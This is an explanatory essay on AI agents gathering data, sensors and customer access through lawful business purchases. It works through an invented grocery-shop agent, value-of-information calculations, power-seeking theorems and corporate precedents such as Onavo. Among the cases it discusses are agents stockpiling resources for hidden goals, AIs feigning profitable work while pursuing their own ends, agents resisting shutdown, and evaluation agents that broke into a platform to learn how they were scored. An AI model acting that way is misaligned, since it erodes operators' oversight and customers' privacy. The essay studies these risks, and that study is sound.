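# Instrumental data acquisition by AI systems through ordinary commercial activity

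## What instrumental data acquisition is

An AI system engages in instrumental data acquisition when it acquires data, sensors or access to users as a resource for ends beyond the task that justified acquiring them. Privacy law has dealt for decades with companies that collect more personal information than they need, and AI safety researchers study systems that gather resources because resources help with almost any goal. Both concerns apply to an AI system that runs part of a business. It can sign up customers, order cameras and buy records, and each of these is a lawful transaction with a commercial reason. The transaction alone does not show whether the system is acquiring these things only for the business or also stockpiling them for some other use.

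### Agents, operators and instrumental goals

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or money. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires that the system make plans, adapt when outcomes are uncertain and work with little to no human oversight. A system that drafts an advertisement, pays for the slot, reads the week's sales and revises the campaign meets this definition, but a chatbot that only drafts the advertisement on request does not. The developer is the company that makes the underlying model, the operator is the organisation that deploys the agent, and the user is the person the agent serves, such as a shop manager who gives it instructions. The operator formally owns whatever the agent buys.

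An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps to reach another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), uses tax returns as an everyday example. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but filing prevents trouble that would interfere with most of a person's other goals. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, and information is an obvious candidate. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects such agents to acquire it "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors", and retailers already routinely use trading and better sensors.

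Instrumental data acquisition does not require a desire for power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a business example in which an AI system gathers resources simply because that is an effective way to make a supply chain efficient. Below, "seeks" and "goal" mean only that the system selects steps because they make some outcome more likely.

### How data, sensors and user access differ from money

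Money and computing power are the usual examples of resources that an AI system might accumulate. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence. Its examples of unintended power-seeking include gaining unauthorised "sources of information, or channels of influence", both of which can be bought in ordinary markets.

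Data are records about people, places or transactions. Unlike money, they remain available after use. A business that uses a customer list to send out coupons can copy the list at almost no cost and use it next year for something nobody had in mind at the time of purchase. Its accounts would show a $5,000 purchase of shelving but not this reuse. A business can also infer facts that its data don't record, such as a pregnancy or an illness from a shopping history. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), inference may reveal sensitive facts that nobody disclosed, and deletion becomes much harder once an agent's memory is bound up with its tasks. The legal principle of purpose limitation bars companies from using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one, but *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) finds that privacy laws mostly focus on collection and don't address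 repurposed data.

Sensors are devices or software that keep recording, such as a camera, a till that logs every basket or a phone app with permission to read the phone's location. A purchased file starts to go out of date the day it arrives, but a sensor, once installed, keeps collecting new data without any further decision for a manager to review. This is hard to reconcile with rules that fix purposes in advance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about the data governance article of the EU's AI Act, which assumes that personal data arrive at identifiable moments and for defined purposes, whereas an agent may gather much of the data that shape its behaviour after deployment.

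User access is a standing channel to people or their accounts, through which an agent can learn about them and act on them. In a shop, these people are mostly customers and only rarely the "user" who instructs the agent. Mailing lists and apps that send notifications are both examples. Unlike a sensor, such a channel carries messages in both directions. An agent with a channel to 10,000 people can try one wording on half of them and a second on the rest, then keep whichever works better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists personalised interactions through social media or chatbots among the channels by which an AI system can affect the world, and persuasion among the capabilities relevant to loss of control.

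The three resources are worth more together, so a reviewer who values each purchase separately will tend to underestimate the total. For example, a household file can be used to choose whom to approach, an app to deliver the message, and cameras at the door to check whether more people came. The contrast with money has limits, though. People delete apps, records go out of date, and money is still the most flexible resource because it can buy the others.

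### Three explanations for the same purchase

An agent's task scope is the smallest set of data and access that lets it do its task correctly. Over-acquisition means obtaining anything outside that scope, whatever the reason. Privacy law has a related principle, data minimisation, which *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as the requirement that organisations collect, use or share only necessary personal information. Instrumental data acquisition is harder to identify than over-acquisition because it also involves a purpose, and at least three situations look alike from outside.

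An agent may collect more data than it needs through carelessness or because its tools are too broad, without anyone planning to use the excess. For example, it may need one customer's delivery address but have only a tool that returns the customer's entire record. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned of this in a January 2026 report on agents. The risks it lists include systems that process more personal information than their instructions require and systems connected to databases that their tasks do not need. This happens partly because operators often cannot know at the start exactly which data an open-ended task will require, so they grant wide permissions to be safe.

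In other cases the operator or developer wants the data and the agent collects it for them. Companies tend to define their purposes broadly, and "improving services" can cover nearly anything. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), a lawyers' commentary on the regulator's report, notes that organisations might be tempted to set purposes too broadly or to grant unfettered access to data and systems. The surplus data then serves a human purpose. The ICO holds that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or deploy, so they are responsible both when an agent collects surplus data carelessly and when the company wants it.

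The agent itself may instead seek the data for a further goal. Carlsmith distinguishes misalignment from incompetence. An AI system that tries to make money on the stock market but misjudges a share price is pursuing the right objective incompetently. Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the objective itself, and it can be highly competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company, rather than giving a bad presentation. The faulty objective may come from an honest instruction. The *International AI Safety Report* describes how a goal that a developer or user sets can be an imperfect proxy for what that person wanted. An agent told to raise sales might, in effect, aim to reach more and more households, and continue long after the shops have stopped benefiting.

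Real cases can mix all three, as when a manager asks vaguely for growth, the agent interprets the request too broadly, and a default setting widens the collection further. Published definitions do not always separate them either. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) defines resource acquisition as obtaining computational, financial or informational resources beyond the intended scope, then classes it as a failure in which the agent's objective has diverged from the intended one and the agent works to hide this. But an agent whose database tool has overly broad access also obtains informational resources beyond its intended scope, and its objective may be sound. Counting such incidents as evidence of hidden goals would overstate how common hidden goals are.

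The evidence for careless agents and acquisitive companies is much stronger than the evidence for agents that pursue data for a goal of their own. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that grades the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The review covers systems up to mid-2025, and data acquisition is not among its eight properties. A closer case came in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that their main motive seemed to be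 learning how the evaluation worked out its scores. The agents sought information for an end that nobody had assigned, but they did so by intrusion during a test, not through commercial activity.

### Why ordinary commerce would suit such an agent

Writers on catastrophic risk mostly worry about AI agents with goals of their own, because such agents could use what they acquire in later attempts to escape human control. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines AI systems that appear to be working hard to make profits for a company while they use its servers for their own ends. He adds that the authorities would find it very hard to detect a base of operations that officially belongs to humans. The scenario is openly speculative and assumes that the systems are already hostile. Commercial data acquisition would require less pretence, since the profitable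 work could be entirely real.

Commerce is a convenient way for a resource-seeking agent to acquire data for three reasons. Each step is lawful, so it is unlikely to raise concern. Each step has a business reason, which colleagues and journalists will readily supply if the agent does not. And many honest firms take the same step every month, so it is almost no evidence of motive. If an honest agent and a resource-seeking agent are equally likely to launch a loyalty app, for example, the launch is no evidence either way. The agent also doesn't need a grand plan. Carlsmith points out in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) that an AI system might at first seek only somewhat more freedom or resources.

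Sceptics reply that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would serve many of his goals, but that he still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This is a good reply to scenarios involving theft and violence, but it has less force against purchases, which raise few moral objections. Thorstad has no such objection to earning money, and hopes to be paid every month. Collecting a salary is harmless, however, and most lawful acquisition may be too. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay goes further and argues that AI systems that accumulated wealth lawfully would be far less bad than violent ones, and perhaps not very bad at all.

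### The shop case

In this invented example, a company that owns three grocery shops deploys an agent to handle their ordering and marketing. The agent has $20,000 a month to spend and an instruction to cut waste and raise sales. In one quarter it takes four steps.

| Step | Business reason | Resource gained | What goes beyond the reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launches a loyalty app that asks for location and contacts | Discounts bring shoppers back, and purchase histories improve ordering | Data, a sensor and user access | Shoppers' movements away from the shops; details of friends who never installed the app |
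| Adds people-counting cameras | Staffing and fresh-food orders can follow the flow of customers | Sensors | Cameras that new software might turn to other uses |
| Buys a broker's file on 40,000 local households | Offers go to likely buyers | Data | Profiles of people who have never visited the shops |
| Offers to buy a failing recipe app with 300,000 accounts | Recipes can promote food that would otherwise go to waste | User access and data | A channel to many people who may live nowhere near the shops |

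A manager could defend every purchase in the table. The recipe app is the hardest to defend because it has more than seven accounts for each household in the broker's file, and three shops can serve only a limited number of people. But human executives also overpay for reach. The app is the easiest purchase to stop because the agent has only proposed it.

All three explanations fit these facts, and the invoices would be identical under each. The agent may have used a standard app template that requests location and contacts by default. The owner may hope to sell advertising to food brands, and may have said so. Or the agent may have favoured whichever option gave it the largest audience, so that it could use that audience later.

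Someone who has to judge this quarter's spending can start by estimating what the agent would gain from more data, which shows where its incentive to acquire data is strongest, and then list the commercial routes open to it. The next step is to measure which data, sensors and accounts fall outside the task scope, and by how much. It makes sense to investigate whose purpose an excess serves only after finding one. To control acquisition, the operator sets limits before the agent collects or buys anything, watches for accumulation across transactions that each look ordinary, and uses the law to block or undo an acquisition where the limits have failed.

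## Estimating what an agent gains from more data

Each of the four steps in the shop case had a business reason, but a reviewer can't tell from the reason alone how much the business stood to gain. Decision theorists call that gain the value of information, meaning how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with a piece of information than without it. The expected result is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. A reviewer who can estimate this value even roughly can compare it with what the agent paid.

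### One weekly order

At one of the three shops, the agent decides each week how much fresh food to order. Demand is equally likely to be high or low. A large order earns $1,000 if demand is high and loses $400 if it is low, because the surplus spoils. A small order earns $300 either way. Without data, the large order averages 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $400 = $300, the same as the small one, so the best the agent can expect is $300 a week.

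With a perfect forecast, the agent orders large only when demand will be high and averages 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $300 = $650. Suppose, more realistically, that the shop's own sales records already give a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whichever way demand goes. After a forecast of high demand, the agent orders large and earns 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $400 = $720 on average. After a forecast of low demand, a large order would lose $120 on average, so the agent orders small and earns $300. Each forecast comes up half the time, so the agent averages $510.

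More data can therefore add at most $650 − $510 = $140 a week to this task. Between 50% and 100% accuracy, each extra percentage point is worth $7 a week.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Expected profit per week | Gain over having no data | Most that further data could add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (a coin toss) | $300 | $0 | $350 |
| 70% | $440 | $140 | $210 |
| 80% | $510 | $210 | $140 |
| 90% | $580 | $280 | $70 |
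| 100% | $650 | $350 | $0 |

Perfect foresight would return $140 a week on this order, so the order can't fully explain why an agent would pay more than that to improve it. If all three shops face the same decision, the limit is $420 a week, or about $1,800 a month, compared with the agent's budget of $20,000 a month.

### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before acting. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of this result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

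The shop's payoffs show why it holds. Multiply each payoff by the probability of its column:

| | High demand | Low demand | Row total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large order | $500 | −$200 | $300 |
| Small order | $150 | $150 | $300 |

Without a forecast, the agent must choose one row and accept both its entries, for a total of $300. With a perfect forecast, it can take the better entry in each column, $500 and $150, for a total of $650. Picking the best entry in each column can never give less than picking one row for all columns. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) gives this as the reason for the general result.

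For an imperfect forecast, the columns stand for the possible signals instead of the true states of demand. The proof then needs one more step. The beliefs that an agent will hold after looking must average out to the beliefs it holds now, which *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) derives from the law of total probability. If P(e) is the probability of signal e, and EU(a | e) is the expected result of act a after that signal, then

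max over a of [ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) ] ≤ Σ P(e) × [ max over a of EU(a | e) ]

The value of the information is the agent's expected payoff when it chooses after seeing the signal, minus its expected payoff when it chooses before. It is zero if the same act is best whatever the signal, and positive if some possible signal would change the agent's choice.

*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves the same inequality for an agent that adds observations to those it already holds, and calls this result a simple case of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Blackwell showed that if adding random noise to one source of information would reproduce another, no decision-maker, whatever its goals, can expect to do better with the noisier source.

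This result makes it hard to infer an agent's motives from its behaviour. An ordering agent that cares only about the weekly order would still accept every free record that might change an order and would have no reason to refuse the others, so it could hoard free data without having any other goal. A reviewer learns more about the agent's motives from what it gives up to get data.

### When more information makes things worse

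Good's proof rests on assumptions that often fail in real businesses. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three: the agent's acts do not change the odds of the states it is uncertain about, the agent carries out its plans, and its probabilities are mathematically well behaved. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false".

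The simplest exception is when data costs more than it is worth. If a perfect forecast costs $200 a week, the shop is left with $450, which is $60 less than it makes with the forecast it already has. The cost includes staff time, storage and the legal risk of holding personal records, as well as the purchase price.

Other people may also react to the agent's data gathering. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that acquiring information can leave people worse off because of how others respond. Suppose the perfect forecast depends on tracking phones, and so many shoppers object and leave that the shop loses $400 a week. The shop now averages $250 a week, less than it made with no data. The agent can't repair this by ignoring the forecast, because the shoppers would still be gone.

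Finally, the agent may reason imperfectly. If a forecast is right only 40% of the time but the agent trusts it and follows it every week, the average falls to $230. An ideal agent would notice and ignore the forecast, or reverse it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) identifies this freedom to ignore a signal as the agent's protection. It considers cautious agents that use a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst expected result within that range. For them, even free information can have negative value if they must act on it, but not if they can choose a plan that disregards it. An automated system that reorders stock directly from a feed does not have that choice.

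### What a price above the ceiling can reveal

The $140 figure applies to one decision, but most data are useful for several. The agent bought the household file to choose who gets offers, but the file might also help it set opening hours or pick a site for a fourth shop. A reviewer would have to add up the gains from every decision within the task, and the agent, or a manager defending it, can nearly always name another decision that the data would help with.

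Fixed costs complicate the comparison too. A broker's smallest package may contain data on 40,000 households, and a camera costs the same to install whether it runs for a week or for five years. A $3,000 camera system that lifts accuracy from 80% to 90% and so earns $70 a week may look excessive in the first month, but it pays for itself in about 43 weeks.

An agent may overspend on data because of an honest mistake rather than a hidden purpose. If it wrongly believes its existing forecast is only 70% accurate, it will pay up to $210 a week for a perfect one, $70 more than it is worth. A reviewer can check what accuracy the agent assumed and whether it corrected the figure once results came in. If the agent keeps overpaying after its own records show the data didn't help, the overspending is harder to excuse as a mistake.

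Valuing purchases one at a time can also overstate their worth to the task. Suppose the app, the cameras and the household file would each, alone, raise accuracy from 80% to 90%, a gain worth $70 a week. Adding the three values gives $210, but even perfect accuracy would add only $140. A reviewer who assesses the purchases separately may still understate their worth as a resource, as in the case of combined data and channels.

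The largest gap in the test is cheap data. Contacts collected through a loyalty app cost the agent almost nothing, so their price won't exceed their value to the task even when that value is small. The shoppers and their friends lose privacy, but the agent takes that into account only if the operator makes it do so. A price above the ceiling is a good reason to ask questions, but a lower price doesn't show that the agent wanted the data only for its task.

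### The argument from convergent goals

The weekly order has a known payoff, but writers on AI risk ask whether they can predict that an agent will seek information even when nobody knows its final goals. Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with almost any goal will have certain "drives", such as acquiring resources, unless their designers specifically counteract them. In Bostrom's 2012 version, now the standard one, an instrumental goal is convergent if achieving it would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations.

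*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) connects this argument to Good's theorem. An agent that declines free information chooses from a menu of gambles, each with its own probabilities for the possible outcomes. If it accepts the information, it can still choose any of those gambles by acting as if it had learned nothing, and it may gain new ones. Tarsney then imagines an agent whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no pattern of preferences ruled out. Offered two menus, one of which contains everything on the other and more, this agent is more likely to choose the larger. If the larger menu extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will give something up or take some risk to get it.

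The best-known formal result comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

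Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [ V(s) − R(s) ]

V(s) is the highest total reward available from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can move to the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose from three states has 3/4. Each additional option increases the agent's power, but by less than the one before.

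The theorem doesn't depend on rewards being drawn this way. At a fork, the right-hand path might lead to everything the left-hand path offers, under different labels, plus something extra. For any reward function that makes it best to go left, swapping the rewards between matching states produces another that makes it best to go right. Going left therefore can't be best for a majority of the rearrangements. Turner and colleagues use symmetries of this kind to prove that optimal agents tend to keep options open. They also prove that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown, which would leave them in a single state for ever.

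The proof covers perfectly optimal behaviour in finite environments with the right symmetries. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later extended the theory from optimal to learned behaviour, which partly answers the objection about optimality.

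The assumption about observation matters most for data. The agent in the theorem always knows which state it is in and chooses optimally, so it has nothing to learn from a camera. The theorem can apply to data only indirectly, if we treat a customer list or an app as something that makes further actions possible. Tarsney's argument applies to information directly.

### Objections and replies

Bostrom infers that agents will pursue what would help them, and Thorstad challenges this inference with the example of robbing a bank. Arguments about human extinction need the stronger claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish this, because they concern keeping options open or avoiding shutdown.

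Thorstad also objects to counting options. In one example, designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. With enough states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But we can infer little about a sensible agent's choices from the number of states if it would see them all as equivalent, and this would undermine the argument about shutdown too.

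A related objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of the values they give these four acts would favour a crime, but this gives no reason to expect one. Counting rearrangements would matter if training could easily have produced any of them, and Thorstad sees no reason to assume that it could. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), makes the same complaint about designers, whom the models leave out. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but that finding one which avoids bad incentives may be hard.

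The 2024 paper also examines a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that fits the shops better. Their agent moves resources between regions of a simple universe. If damaging one region can lower the agent's utility by at most c, and extracting resources from that region lets it gain more than c elsewhere, then its best plans will extract them. In the shops, the region corresponds to shoppers' privacy. If the agent's instruction mentions only waste and sales, c is zero, so any gain is enough. Thorstad finds the result unsurprising and points out that designers choose how much weight each region gets, so they could give the human region a large weight. The reply is fair, but it works only if somebody does choose the weights, and the owner of three grocery shops may never have thought about it.

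Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, doubts that power belongs among the convergent goals. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that without substantial assumptions about how an agent was designed, only a handful of goals converge, namely preserving options, preserving one's current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Even a preference for options need not favour disempowering people, since a world with fewer people may offer fewer options. Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make the thesis trivially true. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but still matter, because they imply that agents may make sacrifices or take risks for a better position, and because they cover more specific goals such as survival and information.

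Tarsney's own reservation is a more serious problem for prediction. He proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and forecast what an agent with unknown goals will choose. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes. A "veto" position lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A "boost" position lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that fears a single disaster and likes everything else equally prefers the veto, because it can rule the disaster out, while even its best boost leaves a 1/12 chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a chance of 1/4 instead of 1/9. Someone who doesn't know which agent they face can't say which position it will seek. Similarly, in the shops, one agent might prefer cameras that prevent the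 worst losses, while another might prefer an app with 300,000 accounts.

Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It may predict little in a world of many competing actors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. An agent that runs three grocery shops is in the second situation.

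These objections are strongest against forecasts of catastrophe. Instrumental data acquisition requires much less, because an agent need only find some extra data useful enough to buy. Thorstad grants that it would not be surprising if AI agents sought a better position to achieve their goals. But the objections do undercut any inference from "data are useful for almost everything" to "this agent is stockpiling data". Experiments can test whether actual models behave this way. An analyst studying a particular deployment also need not assume that the agent's goals are random, because the operator wrote the instruction.

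### Finding out which data an objective rewards

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to test whether an agent's objective gives it reason to observe some variable X. The analyst draws a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the agent's decision and the results that count as success. The analyst then adds an arrow from X to the decision and checks for d-separation, a standard test on causal graphs for whether one variable can carry information about another once certain facts are known. The agent has reason to observe X if, given the decision and the agent's other observations, X is not d-separated from at least one measure of success that the decision can affect.

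X has no value of information if every route is blocked, whatever the numbers in the model, but it has value for at least some numbers if one route is open. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, calls this an observation incentive.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the test with a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their example, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the grade, and gender affects neither. The predictor therefore has an incentive to use the school but not gender. Race adds no information when the school is an input, but if the designers remove the school, race becomes informative and the predictor gains an incentive to obtain it.

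Similarly, a shop owner who deletes purchase histories to protect customers may give the agent a new reason to buy household profiles as a substitute. The method also shows how much the value of data depends on the agent's instructions. The phone numbers of a shopper's friends don't appear to help predict next week's demand for lettuce, so an agent that only orders stock has no reason to want them. If the agent must also raise sales by sending offers, the numbers become relevant because they give it more people to contact.

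An agent may also have an incentive to influence X if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through X to success. Everitt and colleagues apply this test to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts it recommends change users' opinions, which affect clicks, so it may have reason to shift opinions in whatever direction brings more clicks. The researchers propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of users' original preferences, so that changing users' opinions brings no reward. A marketing agent scored on sales is in the same position as the click-rewarded system. An ongoing channel to shoppers lets it both learn and change what they want, so the value of information alone will understate what the channel is worth to it.

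The diagrams show whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is, and they are poorly suited to causal relations that change over time. The analyst must also know the causal structure, although Everitt and colleagues note that much of it often follows from how designers build the agent and its objective. An operator could use a diagram to rule out data with no route to the task, then use figures like those for the weekly order to judge the rest.

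### Features that strengthen or weaken the incentive

The value of more data depends heavily on how the operator frames the goal. If the agent must earn at least $300 a week from the fresh-food order and gets no credit for more, a small order succeeds every time, so even a perfect forecast is worthless to it. If it is told to earn as much as possible, a perfect forecast lets it earn $350 a week more than it would with no data. Under an open-ended goal like this, every improvement in accuracy has some value.

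Data are worth more to an agent with a longer horizon. Data that raise accuracy from 80% to 85% bring in $35 a week, which is $140 over a four-week trial and $1,820 over a year, provided the data stay accurate. An agent that paid $1,000 for the dataset would therefore lose $860 in the trial but gain $820 over the year.

Reusable data add value in a similar way, since one purchase can improve many decisions, including some that may not have arisen yet. An agent that expects new instructions next year has a legitimate reason to keep data it doesn't need for today's task, but to an outside observer this looks the same as stockpiling for a purpose of its own. The agent has much less reason to collect data early if the data expire or can be used for only one decision.

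A budget's effect on an agent's incentive to buy data depends on how the operator counts spending. If the agent's score includes sales and waste but not spending, and unspent money lapses at the end of the month, then buying data doesn't lower its score. Good's theorem then applies almost as if the data were free, and the agent has reason to buy anything that might help. A spending cap limits how much the agent can buy but doesn't change this incentive. The operator can weaken the incentive directly by scoring the agent on profit and subtracting the price of each purchase.

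The last feature is a stopping point. An agent that has to place one order by Friday must stop collecting data and decide, but an agent with a standing task can keep collecting indefinitely unless it has a stopping rule, such as buying nothing that costs more than the remaining gain from perfect foresight. For the weekly order, that limit falls from $140 to $70 once accuracy reaches 90%, and eventually to zero. For the goal "raise sales", no level of sales brings the limit to zero, and the shop agent gets another $20,000 every month to pursue it.

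## Listing the commercial routes to data, sensors and users

An agent with an open-ended goal and a monthly budget can obtain data in many ways, but only a few appear in its accounts as data purchases. Companies used nearly all of these routes long before agents did, so the best-documented cases concern human managers. Investigators can learn from these cases what each route looks like from outside and how people eventually noticed it.

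| Route | What the business offers | What it obtains | Usual business reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuse of by-product data | A service that people already use | Records of how they use it | Improving the service |
| Free products | An app or a service at no charge | A running record of what people do elsewhere | Helping or protecting the customer |
| Serving other firms | A marketplace, software or an AI model | Those firms' sales, files and methods | Running the service |
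| Purchase | Money or goods | Records that somebody else gathered | Marketing, research or stock |
| Cameras, devices and paid observers | Security, convenience or wages | Images, sound and reports from physical places | Safety, staffing or quality checks |
| Standing access to accounts | Help with errands | Stored history and the power to act in the owner's name | The errand requires it |

### Reusing by-product data

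Any business that serves people produces records as a side effect. A till stores what sold and when, and a search engine stores what people typed. The business already holds these records, so it can use them for a new purpose without buying anything, adding a device or asking the customer again.

The best-known account of such reuse is *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) by Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar at Harvard Business School. In Google's first years, Zuboff writes, its servers stored details such as the spelling and phrasing of each search, the results people clicked and how long they stayed. Engineers used these logs to improve the search engine. After the dot-com crash of 2000, investors pressed the company for profits, and Google began using the logs to predict which advertisements each person would click. Zuboff calls data beyond what a service needs to improve itself "behavioural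 surplus", and the business of selling predictions based on it "surveillance capitalism".

A patent application and a share prospectus revealed the change. In 2003 Google engineers applied for a patent on a way to build user profiles for advertising, including by inferring details that users had not supplied. The prospectus for Google's 2004 public share offering showed that revenue had grown from $86 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003, most of it from advertising. An investigator who looked only at what Google collected could have missed the change, because it began with a new use for records the company already had.

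In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), a long review of the book, the critic Evgeny Morozov objects that its explanation is circular, because it attributes firms' gathering of surplus data to surveillance capitalism and then defines surveillance capitalism as whatever such firms do. Morozov thinks ordinary competition for profit and market power would explain the same conduct. He also doubts that data are harmless when a firm uses them to improve its service, since a better service can tie customers to the firm and increase its market power.

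This caution about motive also applies to AI agents. If the need for revenue is enough to explain Google's turn to advertising, it is also enough to explain why an agent starts mining till records after its owner asks for higher sales, even if the agent isn't seeking data for purposes of its own. But Zuboff and Morozov agree that Google found a new use for its logs and disagree about why, and an investigator can usually establish a new use before establishing the motive.

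The new use may also be harder to notice when an agent starts it. At Google, people had to propose the advertising system, and engineers had to build it. An agent that can read a shop's sales records could start using them for something else in the middle of a task, and the only trace might be a log of the files it opened.

### Free products that work as sensors

In 2013 Facebook bought Onavo, an Israeli company. Its app Onavo Protect gave people a free virtual private network (VPN), a service that sends a phone's internet traffic through the provider's servers. Facebook promoted the app as protection against harmful websites. It also analyzed the traffic to see which other apps people used, so that it could follow its competitors, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2017. Providing a VPN doesn't require this analysis. In 2018 a UK parliamentary committee published internal Facebook documents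 that included charts, based on Onavo data, of how many people used WhatsApp and other rival apps.

The most telling evidence came from the security researcher Will Strafach, who examined the app's transmissions in 2018 and found that it reported when a phone's screen was on and how much data the phone had used. It did this even with the VPN off, so web protection can't explain the reports. Later that year Apple told Facebook that the app broke App Store rules on data collection, and Facebook withdrew it from the store. In 2023 an Australian court ordered two Facebook subsidiaries to pay A$20 million for not disclosing this use of the data clearly enough when they promoted the app.

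TechCrunch reported in January 2019 that Facebook had also paid people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install an app called Facebook Research, which gave the company deep access to their phones' traffic. Facebook distributed the app through an Apple programme for companies' internal software, which let it avoid the App Store's review. Facebook replied that participants had agreed and that an app with that name was hardly secret. That is a fair point about consent, but it doesn't explain why Facebook used a channel that Apple reserved for a company's own employees.

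AI companies now make similar offers in people's homes. A writer for The Free Press tried one in Brooklyn, where two cleaners spent two hours on the apartment and a private chef cooked lunch, all for free. The three wore baseball caps with cameras, and the footage went to an AI lab to help train robots to do these chores. MicroAGI, the German company that set up the service, sells the videos or keeps them for itself.

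Unlike Onavo's users, these customers know the terms from the start. One cleaner promised that the writer's face would be blurred, but the footage would still show the layout and contents of the home. Bercan Kilic, a co-founder, said the company cares only about diversity, from lighting and settings to hand sizes. A company that wants variety has a reason to keep filming new homes, however many it has already filmed.

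### Learning from the firms one serves

A company that hosts an online marketplace sees every seller's orders, prices and returns because it needs them to process sales. If it also sells its own products there, it can use those figures to compete with the sellers. In 2020 *The Wall Street Journal*, citing documents and interviews with more than 20 former employees, reported that staff in Amazon's own-brand business had done this. In one case they had studied sales of a small firm's car-boot organiser before Amazon launched similar products. Amazon said that its policies barred employees from using individual sellers' private data and that it would investigate.

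A lookalike product is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can copy an item from a public bestseller list. The former employees and the documents showed that staff had opened the sellers' private records. The European Commission made a similar accusation after its own investigation. Amazon promised in 2022 to stop using such data in its retail business, and the Commission closed the case without finding that Amazon had broken the law. The EU's Digital Markets Act now bans the practice for the largest platforms.

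Many businesses now depend on AI developers in a similar way. In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, Dinneen and Vagle (2026) describe the Amazon affair as a small version of what could happen to these businesses. A developer could learn a trade from its customers' prompts, files and outputs, then sell a competing product. They consider software, law and finance especially exposed, because staff in these fields give the model the substance of their work. If many employees of one firm use the same model, their combined usage could reveal more than any one employee can access.

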